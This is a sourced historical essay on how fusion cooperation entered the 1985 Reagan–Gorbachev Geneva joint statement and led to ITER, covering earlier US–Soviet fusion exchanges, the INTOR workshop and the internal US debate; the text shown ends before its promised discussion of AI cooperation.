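# ITER's origin at the 1985 Geneva summit, and what it implies for US–China cooperation on AI

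## Fusion research and East–West contact before 1985

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building at Cadarache in southern France. Its political origin was the Geneva summit of November 1985, where US President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev closed their joint statement with a call for wide international cooperation on fusion. Their governments were then aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other, which makes ITER a natural case to examine when considering whether the United States and China could work together on artificial intelligence. By the time of the summit, Soviet and Western fusion physicists had been comparing results for almost thirty years, and they already had a joint committee and the outline design of a shared reactor.

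### Fusion, tokamaks and net energy

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. The easiest reaction to achieve combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a free neutron. Pease's *Towards a Controlled Nuclear Fusion Reactor* puts the yield at 17.6 million electronvolts per reaction, of which the neutron carries 14.1 million, whereas burning coal or gas releases a few electronvolts per molecule. Deuterium comes from ordinary water. Tritium is scarce, so a power plant would have to make its own by surrounding the reaction chamber with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it.

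Nuclei repel each other, and they fuse only if they collide at great speed. The fuel therefore has to be extremely hot, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons that physicists call a plasma. It also has to be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it has to hold together long enough to give back more energy than the heating took. Leiser, in *Bringing together fusion research*, an account from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, stated the threshold for deuterium and tritium as a temperature above 100 million degrees and a product of density and time of

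n × t ≈ 10¹⁴ seconds per cubic centimetre.

Magnetic and inertial confinement are the two main ways to reach that product. Magnetic confinement uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma much thinner than air; at 10¹⁴ particles per cubic centimetre, the plasma must keep its heat for about a second. Inertial confinement uses lasers or other drivers to compress a small fuel pellet to densities billions of times higher, so that the fuel burns in the instant before it flies apart. ITER uses magnetic confinement. So did nearly all the East–West work before it, because governments kept most inertial research classified.

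A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Coils around the ring produce a strong field that runs along it, and a current through the plasma adds a second, weaker field. The combined field lines spiral around the ring, which stops particles from drifting into the wall. The Soviet physicists Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm worked out the basic idea in 1950. The name is a Russian acronym for a ring-shaped chamber with magnetic coils.

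In fusion research, "net energy" usually means that the plasma releases more fusion power than the operators put into heating it. ITER's target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio of ten. As of 2025, the best ratio any magnetic fusion machine had reached was 0.67, at the Joint European Torus in England. The ratio leaves out the electricity that the magnets, pumps and heating systems consume, and the losses in turning heat into electricity, so a machine can achieve net energy and still use more electricity than it generates. *INTOR* (Stacey, Gilleland and colleagues, 1980) described a tokamak that would produce about 620 megawatts of fusion power after a few seconds of heating at 75 megawatts. It would have needed some 200 megawatts of electricity to run, and in its first years would have generated only 5 to 10 megawatts.

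### The end of secrecy, 1956–1958

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each began fusion research in secret, unaware that the others were running into much the same difficulties. The Soviet Union was the first to break this secrecy publicly. In April 1956 the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin paid a state visit to Britain and brought Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Kurchatov offered to lecture at Harwell, the centre of British atomic research. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, some 300 physicists heard him describe six years of Soviet work on controlled fusion, with equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs. Soviet teams had passed large currents through deuterium in straight and ring-shaped tubes and had seen neutrons and bursts of X-rays. Kurchatov warned that the neutrons did not prove fusion had taken place.

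Kurchatov's hosts learned little new physics from him, but they learned that the Soviet programme resembled their own and that Moscow was willing to talk about it. Western governments were slower to respond than their scientists. Many officials, above all in Washington, suspected a trick to draw secrets out of naive physicists. Hansard (1956), the official record of British parliamentary debates, shows that a member of the House of Commons asked on 2 May whether Britain could now publish equivalent information. It also records that two weeks later the minister R. A. Butler told the House that Kurchatov's address required no "special acceleration" in the release of atomic research. The American programme, Project Sherwood, came "ever so slightly into the open" that June, in the words of TIME's *Science* (1956).

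Full declassification took until 30 August 1958, when the American and British delegations to a United Nations conference in Geneva jointly announced it. According to *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the two governments cautioned that useful power might still take many years of sustained effort. The Soviet delegation released its own papers at the conference. ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958* quotes the Soviet fusion chief, Lev Artsimovich, who called continued international cooperation a most important factor in success. It also quotes Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, who remarked on how closely the separate programmes had run in parallel.

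The West took more than two years to reply to the Soviet disclosure. By then none of the three countries had a working device to protect, and politicians had gradually accepted that fusion research was basic science with no immediate military use. The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a formal arrangement to exchange fusion information in 1958.

### The T-3 measurement

In most fusion machines of the 1960s, the plasma leaked away much faster than theory predicted, and Lyman Spitzer, who founded Princeton's fusion programme, came to doubt that magnetic confinement could work. In August 1968, at an international conference in Novosibirsk, Artsimovich's group from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow reported that its T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees and held its heat for more than a hundredth of a second. Both figures were about ten times higher than any other laboratory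 had achieved.

Many Western physicists did not believe the Soviet team, which had inferred the temperature indirectly from the plasma's magnetic behaviour. Critics suspected that a small number of very fast electrons had distorted the reading. Physicists also remembered that British scientists had announced fusion in a machine called ZETA in January 1958, then withdrawn the claim within months because they had misjudged the temperature. The British afterwards developed a more direct method, in which they fired a laser into the plasma and recorded the light that the electrons scattered. Fast electrons shift the colour of the light more than slow ones, so the spread of colours gives the temperature. British teams had been practising this on their own plasmas for about five years.

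According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, Artsimovich proposed to Bas Pease, the director of Britain's Culham Laboratory, that a British team use a laser to measure plasma temperatures in T-3. Pease sent Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest and Derek Robinson, with the technician Harry Jones and five tonnes of equipment. They set up at the Kurchatov Institute, the home of the Soviet bomb project, in the spring of 1969. They had to open the machine to fit windows for the laser and mount the optics so that vibration would not spoil the aim. Both sides grew irritable when the equipment gave trouble. By early August the team had used the laser on 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures they measured were around 10 million degrees.

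*Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in *Nature* that November, reported a wider range of temperatures, from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or roughly 1 to 12 million degrees. The results agreed with those from other techniques wherever they could be compared directly. T-3 was still far from a reactor. The product of the highest density in the paper and the confinement time the Soviet group had claimed was about 300 times too low, and the temperature was a tenth of what a reactor needs. But Western laboratories now trusted the Soviet numbers. Princeton converted its main machine into a tokamak and matched the T-3 results within six months, and laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also turned to tokamaks.

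In a 1983 assessment, held in a declassified file in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, the US Department of Energy also recalled that nobody in the West had accepted the tokamak data when they were published and that it "took direct observation during an exchange" to settle the matter. It added that Artsimovich had to some degree coached the teams that built the first American tokamaks during his visits to the United States.

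The episode is the clearest case before 1985 of one side letting the other bring its own instruments into the host's laboratory to check a claim. Several circumstances made the visit easy to agree to. The Soviet group badly wanted others to believe its result, and the British wanted to prove their technique. Both sides accepted the method for measuring the disputed temperature. The visitors also came from Britain, a smaller rival than the United States, although the Culham team's findings reached Washington by telephone before they were published.

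### The 1973 agreement and the joint committee

Regular arrangements between the two governments followed during détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations in the early 1970s. On 21 June 1973, in Washington, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a ten-year agreement on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, one of eleven scientific and technical agreements the two countries concluded between 1972 and 1974. It covered controlled fusion, fast breeder reactors (fission reactors that produce more fuel than they burn) and basic research on the properties of matter. For fusion, the stated aim was "prototype and demonstration-scale thermonuclear reactors", and the agreement allowed joint work at every stage up to industrial operation.

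A US–Soviet protocol of February 1974 set up a Joint Fusion Power Coordinating Committee to review both programmes and plan visits. According to the obituary *Russian Great Passses* (2024), the committee first met in the Soviet Union that year, and Evgeny Velikhov, the new head of the Soviet fusion programme, led his side. It then met every year except 1980. Scientists attended each other's workshops, toured laboratories and sometimes joined an experiment for a few weeks, but the two countries ran no joint experimental programme. Each side paid for its own travellers, and American travel never cost more than 0.17 percent of the US magnetic fusion budget.

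The Department of Energy counted the weeks that visiting scientists spent in the other country under the fusion part of the agreement:

| Year | Americans in the USSR (person-weeks) | Soviets in the US (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 68 | 44 |
| 1975 | 129 | 127 |
| 1976 | 191 | 142 |
| 1977 | 132 | 130 |
| 1978 | 98 or 83 | 63 or 72 |
| 1979 | 33 or 76 | 51 or 119 |
| 1980 | 0 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 0 |
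| 1982 | 24 | 42 |

Visits peaked in 1976, when each side was still discovering what the other had, and then declined. That trend is clear even though the department's tables give different figures for 1978 and 1979, and one of them is based on incomplete files for those years. Politics explains only part of the decline. Washington had already decided to halve the programme by 1980 because it was producing less new information.

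According to the department, the Americans still needed the exchange more than the Soviets did. Soviet scientists could read almost all American work in open journals, but their own papers appeared late and left out details, and they seldom discussed failures with people they did not know. The United States got essentially all its detailed knowledge of the Soviet programme from the visits.

### INTOR, the reactor nobody built

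During the 1970s the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union each began or planned a large tokamak. The next machine would have to test the parts of a real reactor, and it looked too expensive for most national budgets. This led to the International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR) study, a joint design exercise under the IAEA.

Accounts differ on when the INTOR workshop began. ITER's *INTOR* and the anniversary history it published in 2025 trace the project back to the Nixon–Brezhnev meeting of 1973, while *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the workshop from 1979. The best evidence comes from the archives of Japan's National Institute for Fusion Science. *Historical Review of Internationalization in Fusion Research in Japan*, by Iguchi, Tazima and colleagues, draws on those archives to date the steering committee's first meeting to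 20–23 November 1978 and the first working session to 5–16 February 1979. Their companion report, *Internationalization in Fusion Research*, puts the first session in December 1978, but February fits better with what IAEA people wrote at the time. Pease, who chaired the agency's fusion council, said in September 1978 that he expected the work to start early in 1979, and Leiser placed the whole first phase in that year. INTOR therefore began in November 1978. The 1973 agreement was part of its background, but the proposal for the workshop came later and separately.

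David Rose, an American at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the process by calling a meeting in October 1977 and then writing to the head of the IAEA to urge international work on the next machine. When the agency asked governments for comment, the Soviet Union immediately proposed building a tokamak jointly and offered a site on its territory. In August 1978 the fusion council approved only a workshop, which committed nobody to construction. Sigeru Mori of Japan chaired it, with the American Weston Stacey as his deputy.

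The four parties were the European Community, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Each sent four participants to Vienna, where they met four times in 1979 for a total of ten weeks. Between sessions, the participants took what they called homework back to their own laboratories, where about a hundred senior scientists and engineers from each party worked on it. The arrangement did not require anyone to move abroad or hand over hardware.

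After a year the workshop concluded that the world's programmes could build such a reactor and start it around 1990 if governments immediately expanded the supporting research. In the sharpest disagreement over the machine's purpose, the American and Soviet delegations were on the same side. Both wanted to devote its last years to testing materials under heavy neutron bombardment. Japan and, less strongly, the Europeans wanted it to generate substantial electricity and make most of its own tritium, partly because Japan had no weapons industry to supply the gas. The design left both options open. The IAEA published a fuller conceptual design in April 1982.

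Work on INTOR then continued without getting closer to construction. *Pre-ITER History Chronicled by Stacey*, Dean's (2011) review of Stacey's memoir, reports early cost estimates of about $1.5 billion from the Americans and Europeans and $2.3 billion from the Japanese. The heads of the national programmes endorsed the technical findings but declined to commit to construction. They were unsure whether an international reactor would serve them better than one of their own, and Stacey thought the Americans were the most ambivalent. One Japanese participant later described INTOR as a safety net in case the national plans proved too expensive.

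In October 1980 the US Congress adopted the goal of operating an experimental reactor by 1990 and a demonstration plant by 2000. But by the spring of 1982 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that government should supply the scientific data and leave the demonstration of fusion power to industry. The workshop kept refining its design until ITER absorbed it in 1987–88. Dean believes that, for all the workshop's frustrations, a joint reactor would probably not have been a credible proposal in 1985 without it. That seems right, because by then specialists from both blocs had agreed on what such a machine should do and roughly how large it should be.

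### Afghanistan, Poland and Versailles

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 stopped the bilateral visits. The United States cut its support for all eleven scientific agreements, and for two years no fusion scientist travelled in either direction under the 1973 accord. In mid-1981 the two countries agreed to resume the visits on a smaller scale, covering only plasma theory, experimental physics and the technology that experiments directly required. The Americans had asked for the narrower scope because they felt they had gained too little from exchanges on reactor technology and wanted to avoid disputes over transferring useful know-how or equipment to a rival.

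The three parts of the 1973 agreement fared differently. Work on breeder reactors, the area closest to industrial use, stopped and had not recovered by 1983. Basic physics continued throughout, and Soviet scientists spent 238 person-weeks in American laboratories even in 1980. Soviet and American engineers also kept meeting in Vienna to work on INTOR. In 1982, Leiser credited the IAEA's sponsorship with allowing a degree of cooperation that would otherwise have been difficult. An international agency could not make its two largest members pay for a reactor, but it could keep a project going while relations between them were very poor.

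The exchanges were still hard to run after the restart. The paperwork for 11 US–Soviet fusion visits in 1982 took a third of one official's working time, plus time from the supervisors and agencies that had to approve it. According to the Department of Energy, this was more effort than conducting 56 visits with Japan. Even so, American scientists who had come to see the exchange as a burden before the break returned from the 1982 visits in favour of keeping it.

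The United States imposed a second round of sanctions in December 1981 over martial law in Poland, and let three of the eleven agreements lapse the following year. The atomic energy agreement was due to expire in June 1983. The Department of Energy wanted to renew it for its scientific value. The White House science office doubted that value and warned that visiting Soviet groups routinely included people with links to the KGB, the Soviet security service. The intelligence agencies saw both a chance to learn about Soviet work and a risk of losing American technology, and advised limiting the exchanges to theory and data analysis. The State Department favoured renewal partly because it could then tighten or relax restrictions on the visits as relations changed. It also proposed pairing renewal with an appeal for Sakharov, the co-inventor of the tokamak, whom the Soviet authorities had banished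 from Moscow. His wife had asked American diplomats to keep the agreement alive so that visiting physicists could go on raising his case.

On 23 June 1983 Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz that the president approved renewal and the appeal for Sakharov, and that he recommended an interagency review of each exchange to protect sensitive technology. Clark's memorandum is in the second part of the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements* file.

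Western governments were meanwhile discussing the next large fusion machine among themselves. G7 leaders met at Versailles in June 1982 and began a programme of scientific cooperation that included a Fusion Working Group. Michael Roberts, who directed the international side of the American fusion programme, told Degitz (2015), in *Michael Roberts*, that the group worked hard on a common Western "roadmap" and that by 1984 and 1985 conditions were good for joint work. Velikhov told Petrov (2015), in *Evgeny Velikhov*, that Europe and the United States had gone ahead without the Soviet Union because relations had cooled over Afghanistan, and that their negotiations then stalled. He said he took the idea of a joint reactor to Gorbachev in 1985 because of that stall.

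## How fusion entered the Geneva joint statement

Memos and diplomatic records from 1985 document the fusion proposal almost week by week. Velikhov gave the idea to Gorbachev before a trip to Paris in early October, and Gorbachev raised it there with the French president, François Mitterrand. On 25 October the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed to the Americans that several countries build a prototype reactor together. Officials in Washington argued over the offer for less than four weeks. Reagan and Gorbachev then endorsed fusion cooperation in one sentence at the end of their joint statement, without mentioning a reactor.

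### From Velikhov to Mitterrand

Velikhov had unusual access to Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader. They had been friends since their student days at Moscow State University, according to ITER's *Gorbachev*, and by 1985 Velikhov was also Gorbachev's scientific adviser. On 11 March, the day Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party, Reagan wrote to invite him to Washington. Gorbachev replied on 24 March that he accepted the idea of a meeting but that it need not end with signing major documents (National Security Archive, *To the Geneva Summit*, 2005).

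Velikhov told Petrov that two ideas for joint projects came up before Gorbachev's trip to France. One was a very large particle accelerator, and the other was fusion, which Velikhov said he had suggested himself.

On 19 and 20 September, the Joint Fusion Power Coordinating Committee met at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. Velikhov led the Soviet delegation and Roberts led the American one, though Roberts told Degitz that he ranked far below Velikhov. At about this time, Velikhov raised the idea with Roberts at a restaurant in Vienna. By Velikhov's account, Roberts was certain nothing would come of it. Roberts recalled that two weeks after the committee met, Velikhov was in a meeting with Gorbachev and Mitterrand.

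A British record from the following month, *Anglo/French Summit, 18 November 1985* (1985), confirms that Gorbachev raised fusion in Paris. On 18 November, the day before the Geneva summit opened, the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, asked his French counterpart, Roland Dumas, what France thought of the proposal. Dumas replied that Gorbachev had brought it up during his visit and that France had told him it was in favour in principle. He was cautious about the practical side because France was already helping to pay for the Joint European Torus in England, and its response would have to take that into account. Howe said much the same about Britain.

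Velikhov remembered more enthusiasm, saying that Mitterrand seized on the idea immediately and that Mitterrand's recommendation helped put fusion on the Geneva agenda. The British record gives little support to the second claim. Dumas believed that US Secretary of State George Shultz had discussed fusion on a recent visit to Moscow, but he did not know the American position. Mitterrand could have written to Reagan without telling his foreign minister, though that seems unlikely because France would have been a partner in the project.

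### The American list

Washington was meanwhile preparing its own offers. On 23 September Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, sent a set of ideas to Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. Matlock was worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet officials had made SDI almost the only subject of discussion before the summit, and he wanted to draw attention to regional wars and to contacts between the two societies. His memo and its attachments are in the Reagan Library's *CHRON September 1985 (4)* (1985).

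The list was long and partly whimsical. It included exchanges of at least 5,000 undergraduates a year in each direction, a seat for a Soviet cosmonaut on the space shuttle, jointly staffed institutes for medical research, educational software for Soviet schools, a weekly hour of American football for Soviet television, and a race from Washington to Moscow. Matlock's group thought that a large expansion of contacts would draw attention to how closed Soviet society was, which they considered one of its greatest weaknesses. They liked the software proposal because the United States would look generous while helping information circulate more freely in the Soviet Union.

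Fusion was not on the list, even though the two countries' fusion committee had met in Moscow three days earlier. The revised exchange proposals that the State Department gave the Soviet government on 18 October did not include fusion either.

### Shevardnadze's proposal

Shultz and Shevardnadze met for a working breakfast in New York on 25 October. Shevardnadze mostly discussed missiles, nuclear tests and radars, but towards the end he turned to fusion. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he proposed that the socialist countries, China, the United States, Western Europe and Japan build a prototype reactor together. He pointed out that such a project had been under development at the IAEA since 1978, a reference to the INTOR workshop, and said it was time to begin work on the prototype, after which commercial reactors could follow.

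Shevardnadze added that the project would not conflict with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that restricted missile defences. The two governments were then arguing over whether SDI would break that treaty, so the remark suggests that Soviet officials expected someone in Washington to connect the reactor with SDI. Shevardnadze accepted that the Americans would need time to study the idea and proposed discussing it again when Shultz came to Moscow in early November.

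At one o'clock on 4 November, Alvin Trivelpiece, the director of energy research at the Department of Energy, telephoned Julian Nall, the national intelligence officer for science and technology. He asked Nall to alert William Casey, the director of the CIA, that Energy Secretary John Herrington would soon call him about Shevardnadze's offer. Casey and Nall recorded in *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (1985) that Herrington did call, and that Casey passed on Trivelpiece's name so that the agency's weapons analysts could contact him. The proposal had reached the heads of the Department of Energy and the CIA within ten days of the breakfast.

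Shultz saw Gorbachev in Moscow on 5 November. The index to the State Department's published records lists fusion among the subjects they discussed, which supports what Dumas told Howe. The meeting was otherwise rough. Six days later, Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador, warned in a cable that Reagan should expect contentious discussions in Geneva. Hartman was pleased that the administration was steering public attention away from a possible "imprecise communique or vaguely-worded pseudo-agreement".

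### Keyworth's two memos

Before the summit, George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, wrote two memos about scientific cooperation. He suggested a broad American initiative in the first and opposed the fusion project in the second. Both memos, and the replies to the first, are in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (5)* (1985).

Keyworth sent the first memo to John Poindexter, McFarlane's deputy, on 18 October, a week before Shevardnadze's offer. It does not mention fusion. He suggested that Reagan speak to Gorbachev about science as critical to the future of mankind, then propose that their science advisers choose the fields for joint work. He thought the lack of detail was an advantage because Gorbachev could reject a "flashy isolated initiative" in space or health, or make it depend on something else, but could hardly refuse scientific cooperation in general without looking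 bad. Keyworth expected the plan to give American intelligence better access to leading Soviet scientists, limit Soviet visits to advanced university laboratories and blunt Soviet propaganda about SDI, and he drafted possible headlines. One disadvantage he noted was that people might mistake the plan for a return to détente.

The State Department advised against it on 1 November. Its officials thought the plan was too broad and that there was too little time to get the agencies to agree on it. A committee of 22 agencies already coordinated exchanges with the Soviet Union, and the officials did not want to reorganise that system. They were also concerned about the treatment of Sakharov and his wife, Elena Bonner. The Soviet authorities had just given Bonner permission to travel abroad, but Sakharov's condition seemed to be getting worse. The department had also heard that dissident scientists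 were dismayed by signs of a return to "business as usual". Matlock found the idea attractive in principle but agreed with these arguments, and he drafted a polite refusal for Poindexter to sign.

In his second memo, to McFarlane on 14 November, Keyworth complained about how the administration was choosing scientific projects for the summit. His first example was an American offer of cooperation in space, which the Soviet government had rejected and used as an occasion to attack SDI. His second was a plan for a $3.5 billion multilateral fusion programme with a prototype reactor, which he described as a response to a Soviet overture. In both cases, he wrote, officials had let political usefulness outweigh the science, the cost and the danger of giving away technology.

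Keyworth's budget argument was strong. The administration had set zero growth for the domestic fusion programme and ruled out demonstration projects, so a joint prototype would have contradicted its policy. He also argued that the project would further divide American scientists over SDI just as the government was trying to recruit them for it. But he had an institutional stake in the dispute. His October plan would have given him a large part in choosing the fields, and in the second memo he announced a new working group to set priorities under a council he chaired. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who also opposed the fusion project, was among those who received blind copies.

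On the same day, Matlock sent McFarlane draft talking points for Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev. In the last formal session, on the afternoon of 20 November, Reagan was to say that he was glad Gorbachev had accepted some of his proposals and add, "We liked most of yours, including the international fusion project." Matlock was evidently counting on American agreement while the president's science adviser was still objecting.

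The folder contains no reply to Keyworth's objection, so it is unclear who overruled him or whether anyone did so formally. Charles Newstead, a State Department fusion physicist who took part in the preparations, recalled in 2009 that officials had several "shouting matches" over the proposal in the White House Situation Room. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* retells his account. Newstead gave it many years after the events, but Keyworth's memo makes it believable.

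### The text of 21 November

The two delegations released the joint statement in Geneva at ten in the morning on 21 November. Under the first of its thirteen headings, the leaders agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Under the last, "Fusion Research", they stressed the potential importance of controlled fusion for peaceful purposes and "advocated the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in obtaining this energy source, which they called essentially inexhaustible.

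That sentence committed nobody to building anything. It named no partners, budget, site, timetable or responsible agency, and it left out the prototype that Shevardnadze had proposed. Several other items in the White House's *Joint Statement* (1985) were more definite. The leaders agreed to open consulates in New York and Kiev, resume cooperation on cancer and hold consultations on environmental programmes the following year. They had their agencies draw up specific plans for educational and sports exchanges, which they would review at their next meeting. They promised no plan or review for fusion. Either government could have kept its word just by continuing the annual committee meetings and the INTOR workshop.

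The sentence did put both leaders on record in favour of cooperation, which officials and scientists could cite when they asked for more, and supporters did so. A 1988 Los Angeles Times article, *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born*, described the Geneva communiqué as "specific encouragement" for an East–West reactor. The State Department's index also lists fusion under National Security Decision Directive 209, in which the White House set out how to implement the summit's decisions.

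*Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), a White House fact sheet issued at the same hour as the joint statement, treats the statement's term "controlled thermonuclear fusion" as another name for magnetic fusion. On that reading, the offer excluded inertial confinement. The fact sheet puts an inexhaustible supply of fusion energy in the middle or late twenty-first century. It also states that American and allied participation would follow the rules of COCOM, the Western committee that coordinated limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

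According to the same fact sheet, the United States and the Soviet Union were consulting other countries that could contribute. Those consultations cannot have gone far, because three days earlier the French foreign minister did not know the US position.

Fusion was one of the Geneva summit's lasting results, but at the time it was one of the vaguest, because the joint statement only expressed support for it. Two other results were finished agreements. Reagan and Gorbachev attended the signing of an agreement on scientific, educational and cultural exchanges, and their governments had completed a set of air safety measures for the North Pacific with Japan. The statement therefore contradicts William Martin, the executive secretary of the NSC in 1985, who in 2012 called fusion "the only tangible product agreed upon" in Geneva. ITER was under construction by then, and no other item had led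 to a machine of that kind. But the leaders had also endorsed the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the 1987 treaty that abolished those missiles was at least as tangible.

### Why fusion got through

The Soviet government replied to the American exchange proposals on 13 November, six days before the summit. Shultz told Reagan that the answer was more positive than might have been expected. It shows, together with the memos and the joint statement, what happened to the main scientific and social projects that officials considered that autumn:

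| Proposal | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed cooperation in space | United States | The Soviet government declined and brought up SDI |
| Exchanges of 5,000 undergraduates and 5,000 school pupils each way | United States | The Soviet reply cut these to 300 specialists and graduate students and a few small groups of children |
| Regular talks on terrorism, alcoholism and drugs | United States | The Soviet reply ignored them |
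| School software, language study and scholarships | United States | The leaders included them in the joint statement |
| Cancer research | United States | The leaders agreed to resume it |
| A review of joint science by the two science advisers | Keyworth | The State Department and NSC staff rejected it |
| A prototype fusion reactor | Soviet Union | The leaders endorsed fusion cooperation without mentioning a reactor |

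Because fusion was a Soviet idea, the Americans did not have to worry that Gorbachev would turn it down, as his government had done with space, or treat it as a disguised defence of SDI. Accepting it also gave Reagan something to offer in return for Soviet agreement to his own projects, and Matlock used it that way in the talking points.

The State Department's objections to Keyworth's October plan would have applied only partly to fusion. Sakharov's treatment was just as much a problem, and there was even less time. But fusion did not require a new structure, because the bilateral committee and the INTOR workshop already existed. Officials could endorse more of this work without settling how all scientific relations with the Soviet Union should work.

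Vague wording also helped. Keyworth's strongest argument was about money, and the final sentence contained no funding commitment. The White House could welcome cooperation at Geneva and postpone resolving the conflict with its own budget policy.

The state of the arms talks probably mattered as well. The Soviet side had been asking for a concluding document since Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 12 September, but the National Security Archive notes that the two governments reached Geneva without a draft because their agendas were so different. They remained deadlocked on strategic weapons, the largest subject. Any statement of substantial length had to be filled with matters on which they already agreed, and by then both governments favoured fusion. This is inferred from the timing, since the November memos contain no explanation for the form of the final text.

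### Who deserves the credit

Participants have since given different accounts of where the project came from. ITER's histories present it as Gorbachev's offer, prompted by Velikhov. In a 2012 letter to Trivelpiece, quoted by ITER, Martin credited Trivelpiece and Velikhov with crafting the concept together. Roberts emphasised decades of exchanges and the Western planning that followed the Versailles summit.

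The documents of 1985 consistently attribute the offer to the Soviets. In the American record of the New York breakfast, Shevardnadze proposes the reactor. Nall's note to Casey, based on a phone call with Trivelpiece, also attributes the proposal to Shevardnadze, and Keyworth called it a Soviet overture. A month earlier, Matlock had drawn up a long list of American ideas that did not include it.

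Velikhov very probably did give Gorbachev the idea, as he claimed, although the evidence is mainly his own recollection thirty years later. He misremembered one detail, placing Matlock in the State Department when in 1985 Matlock was on the NSC staff. But the British record confirms that Gorbachev raised fusion in Paris, and Roberts remembered Velikhov being at the meeting there. Velikhov also ran the Soviet fusion programme and advised Gorbachev on science, so he was the obvious person to have suggested it.

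Martin's version is less convincing. He was writing to one of the two men he praised, 27 years after the event, and his letter contains errors. He dated Reagan's "evil empire" speech to 1984, but Reagan gave it in March 1983. He also wrote that the United States then had no positive relations with Moscow, but the State Department counted seven scientific and technical agreements in force in November 1985. Trivelpiece and Velikhov knew each other well, and they may have talked about a joint reactor before Shevardnadze proposed one. But Velikhov, who would have co-authored any such plan, described the proposal as his own and remembered Trivelpiece as a colleague whose department supported it. The papers show Trivelpiece helping to move a Soviet offer through the US government, where his help was important because the offer faced opposition.

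The earlier groundwork explains why Shevardnadze's offer was technically credible. Velikhov said in ITER's *Conceived in Geneva* (2016) that fusion scientists had known they could build the next big machine only through a large international collaboration. They had shared this view for years without persuading any government to commit, and even Roberts did not expect the 1985 proposal to succeed. Velikhov used his access to Gorbachev to turn the idea into a diplomatic offer, and Matlock, Trivelpiece and the State Department got a much weaker version accepted.

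### What each leader wanted

Gorbachev went to Geneva mainly to stop SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986) recounts that in October his government had offered to halve strategic nuclear forces if the United States gave up the programme. He also wanted to reduce the burden of strategic weapons so that he could reform the Soviet economy. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, this wish helped Shultz persuade a wavering Reagan to hold the summit, despite objections from Weinberger and other hard-liners.

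A joint fusion reactor could give Gorbachev a visible project in which the Soviet Union was an equal partner, though it would not have relieved the Soviet budget. In a cable of 11 November, Hartman described Gorbachev's "combative insistence" that the Americans treat his country as their equal. Velikhov said in a 2005 interview, which ITER reproduces in part, that fusion was one of the fields in which Soviet scientists could work on equal terms with those of any country. Shevardnadze told Shultz that a joint reactor would also show how states could cooperate peacefully. Keyworth thought the project would benefit Moscow by weakening scientific support for SDI, but he offered no evidence that the Soviet leadership intended this.

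Reagan seems to have cared more about contact between Americans and Soviets than about fusion energy. Roberts told Degitz he had heard after the summit that Reagan liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together. That is hearsay recalled three decades later, but it fits the talking points. Matlock put the fusion line in a session on bringing the two societies closer together, which Reagan was to describe as one of the most effective ways to avoid war over the long term. None of the November papers suggests that Reagan expected fusion to solve an energy problem, and his administration was holding the American fusion programme's budget flat.

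Writers sometimes call the fusion item a gesture of détente, which is misleading as an account of American policy in 1985. Reagan's officials regarded détente as a failure and took care not to appear to repeat it. Keyworth listed that appearance as a risk of his first plan, and in his second memo he complained that the government was still managing exchanges through committees left over from "a detente exercise". Matlock's group preferred dealing with specific wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and elsewhere to general codes of conduct like the one Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in 1972. The term is fair if it means a sign that two hostile governments wanted a better relationship, and it fits the method, since Nixon and Brezhnev had also used scientific agreements this way.

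Relations had still not eased much by the summit. On 19 November Gorbachev told Reagan that if the United States built a missile defence, the Soviet Union would not reduce its strategic weapons and would respond with a simpler and more effective system. The next day Reagan offered to share any defence that worked, but Gorbachev did not change his position. They accepted the principle of halving their nuclear arms but left Geneva still divided over missile defence. Fusion could go into the statement because it did not require either leader to give way on that issue.

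Reagan's staff also planned for him to link cooperation to human rights. He was to raise the subject in his private meeting with Gorbachev on 20 November, hours before the session in which he was to welcome the fusion project. His talking points had him explain that Congress controlled funding for cooperative projects, and that the money would be hard to get unless the Soviet human rights record improved.

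## How close magnetic fusion was to weapons

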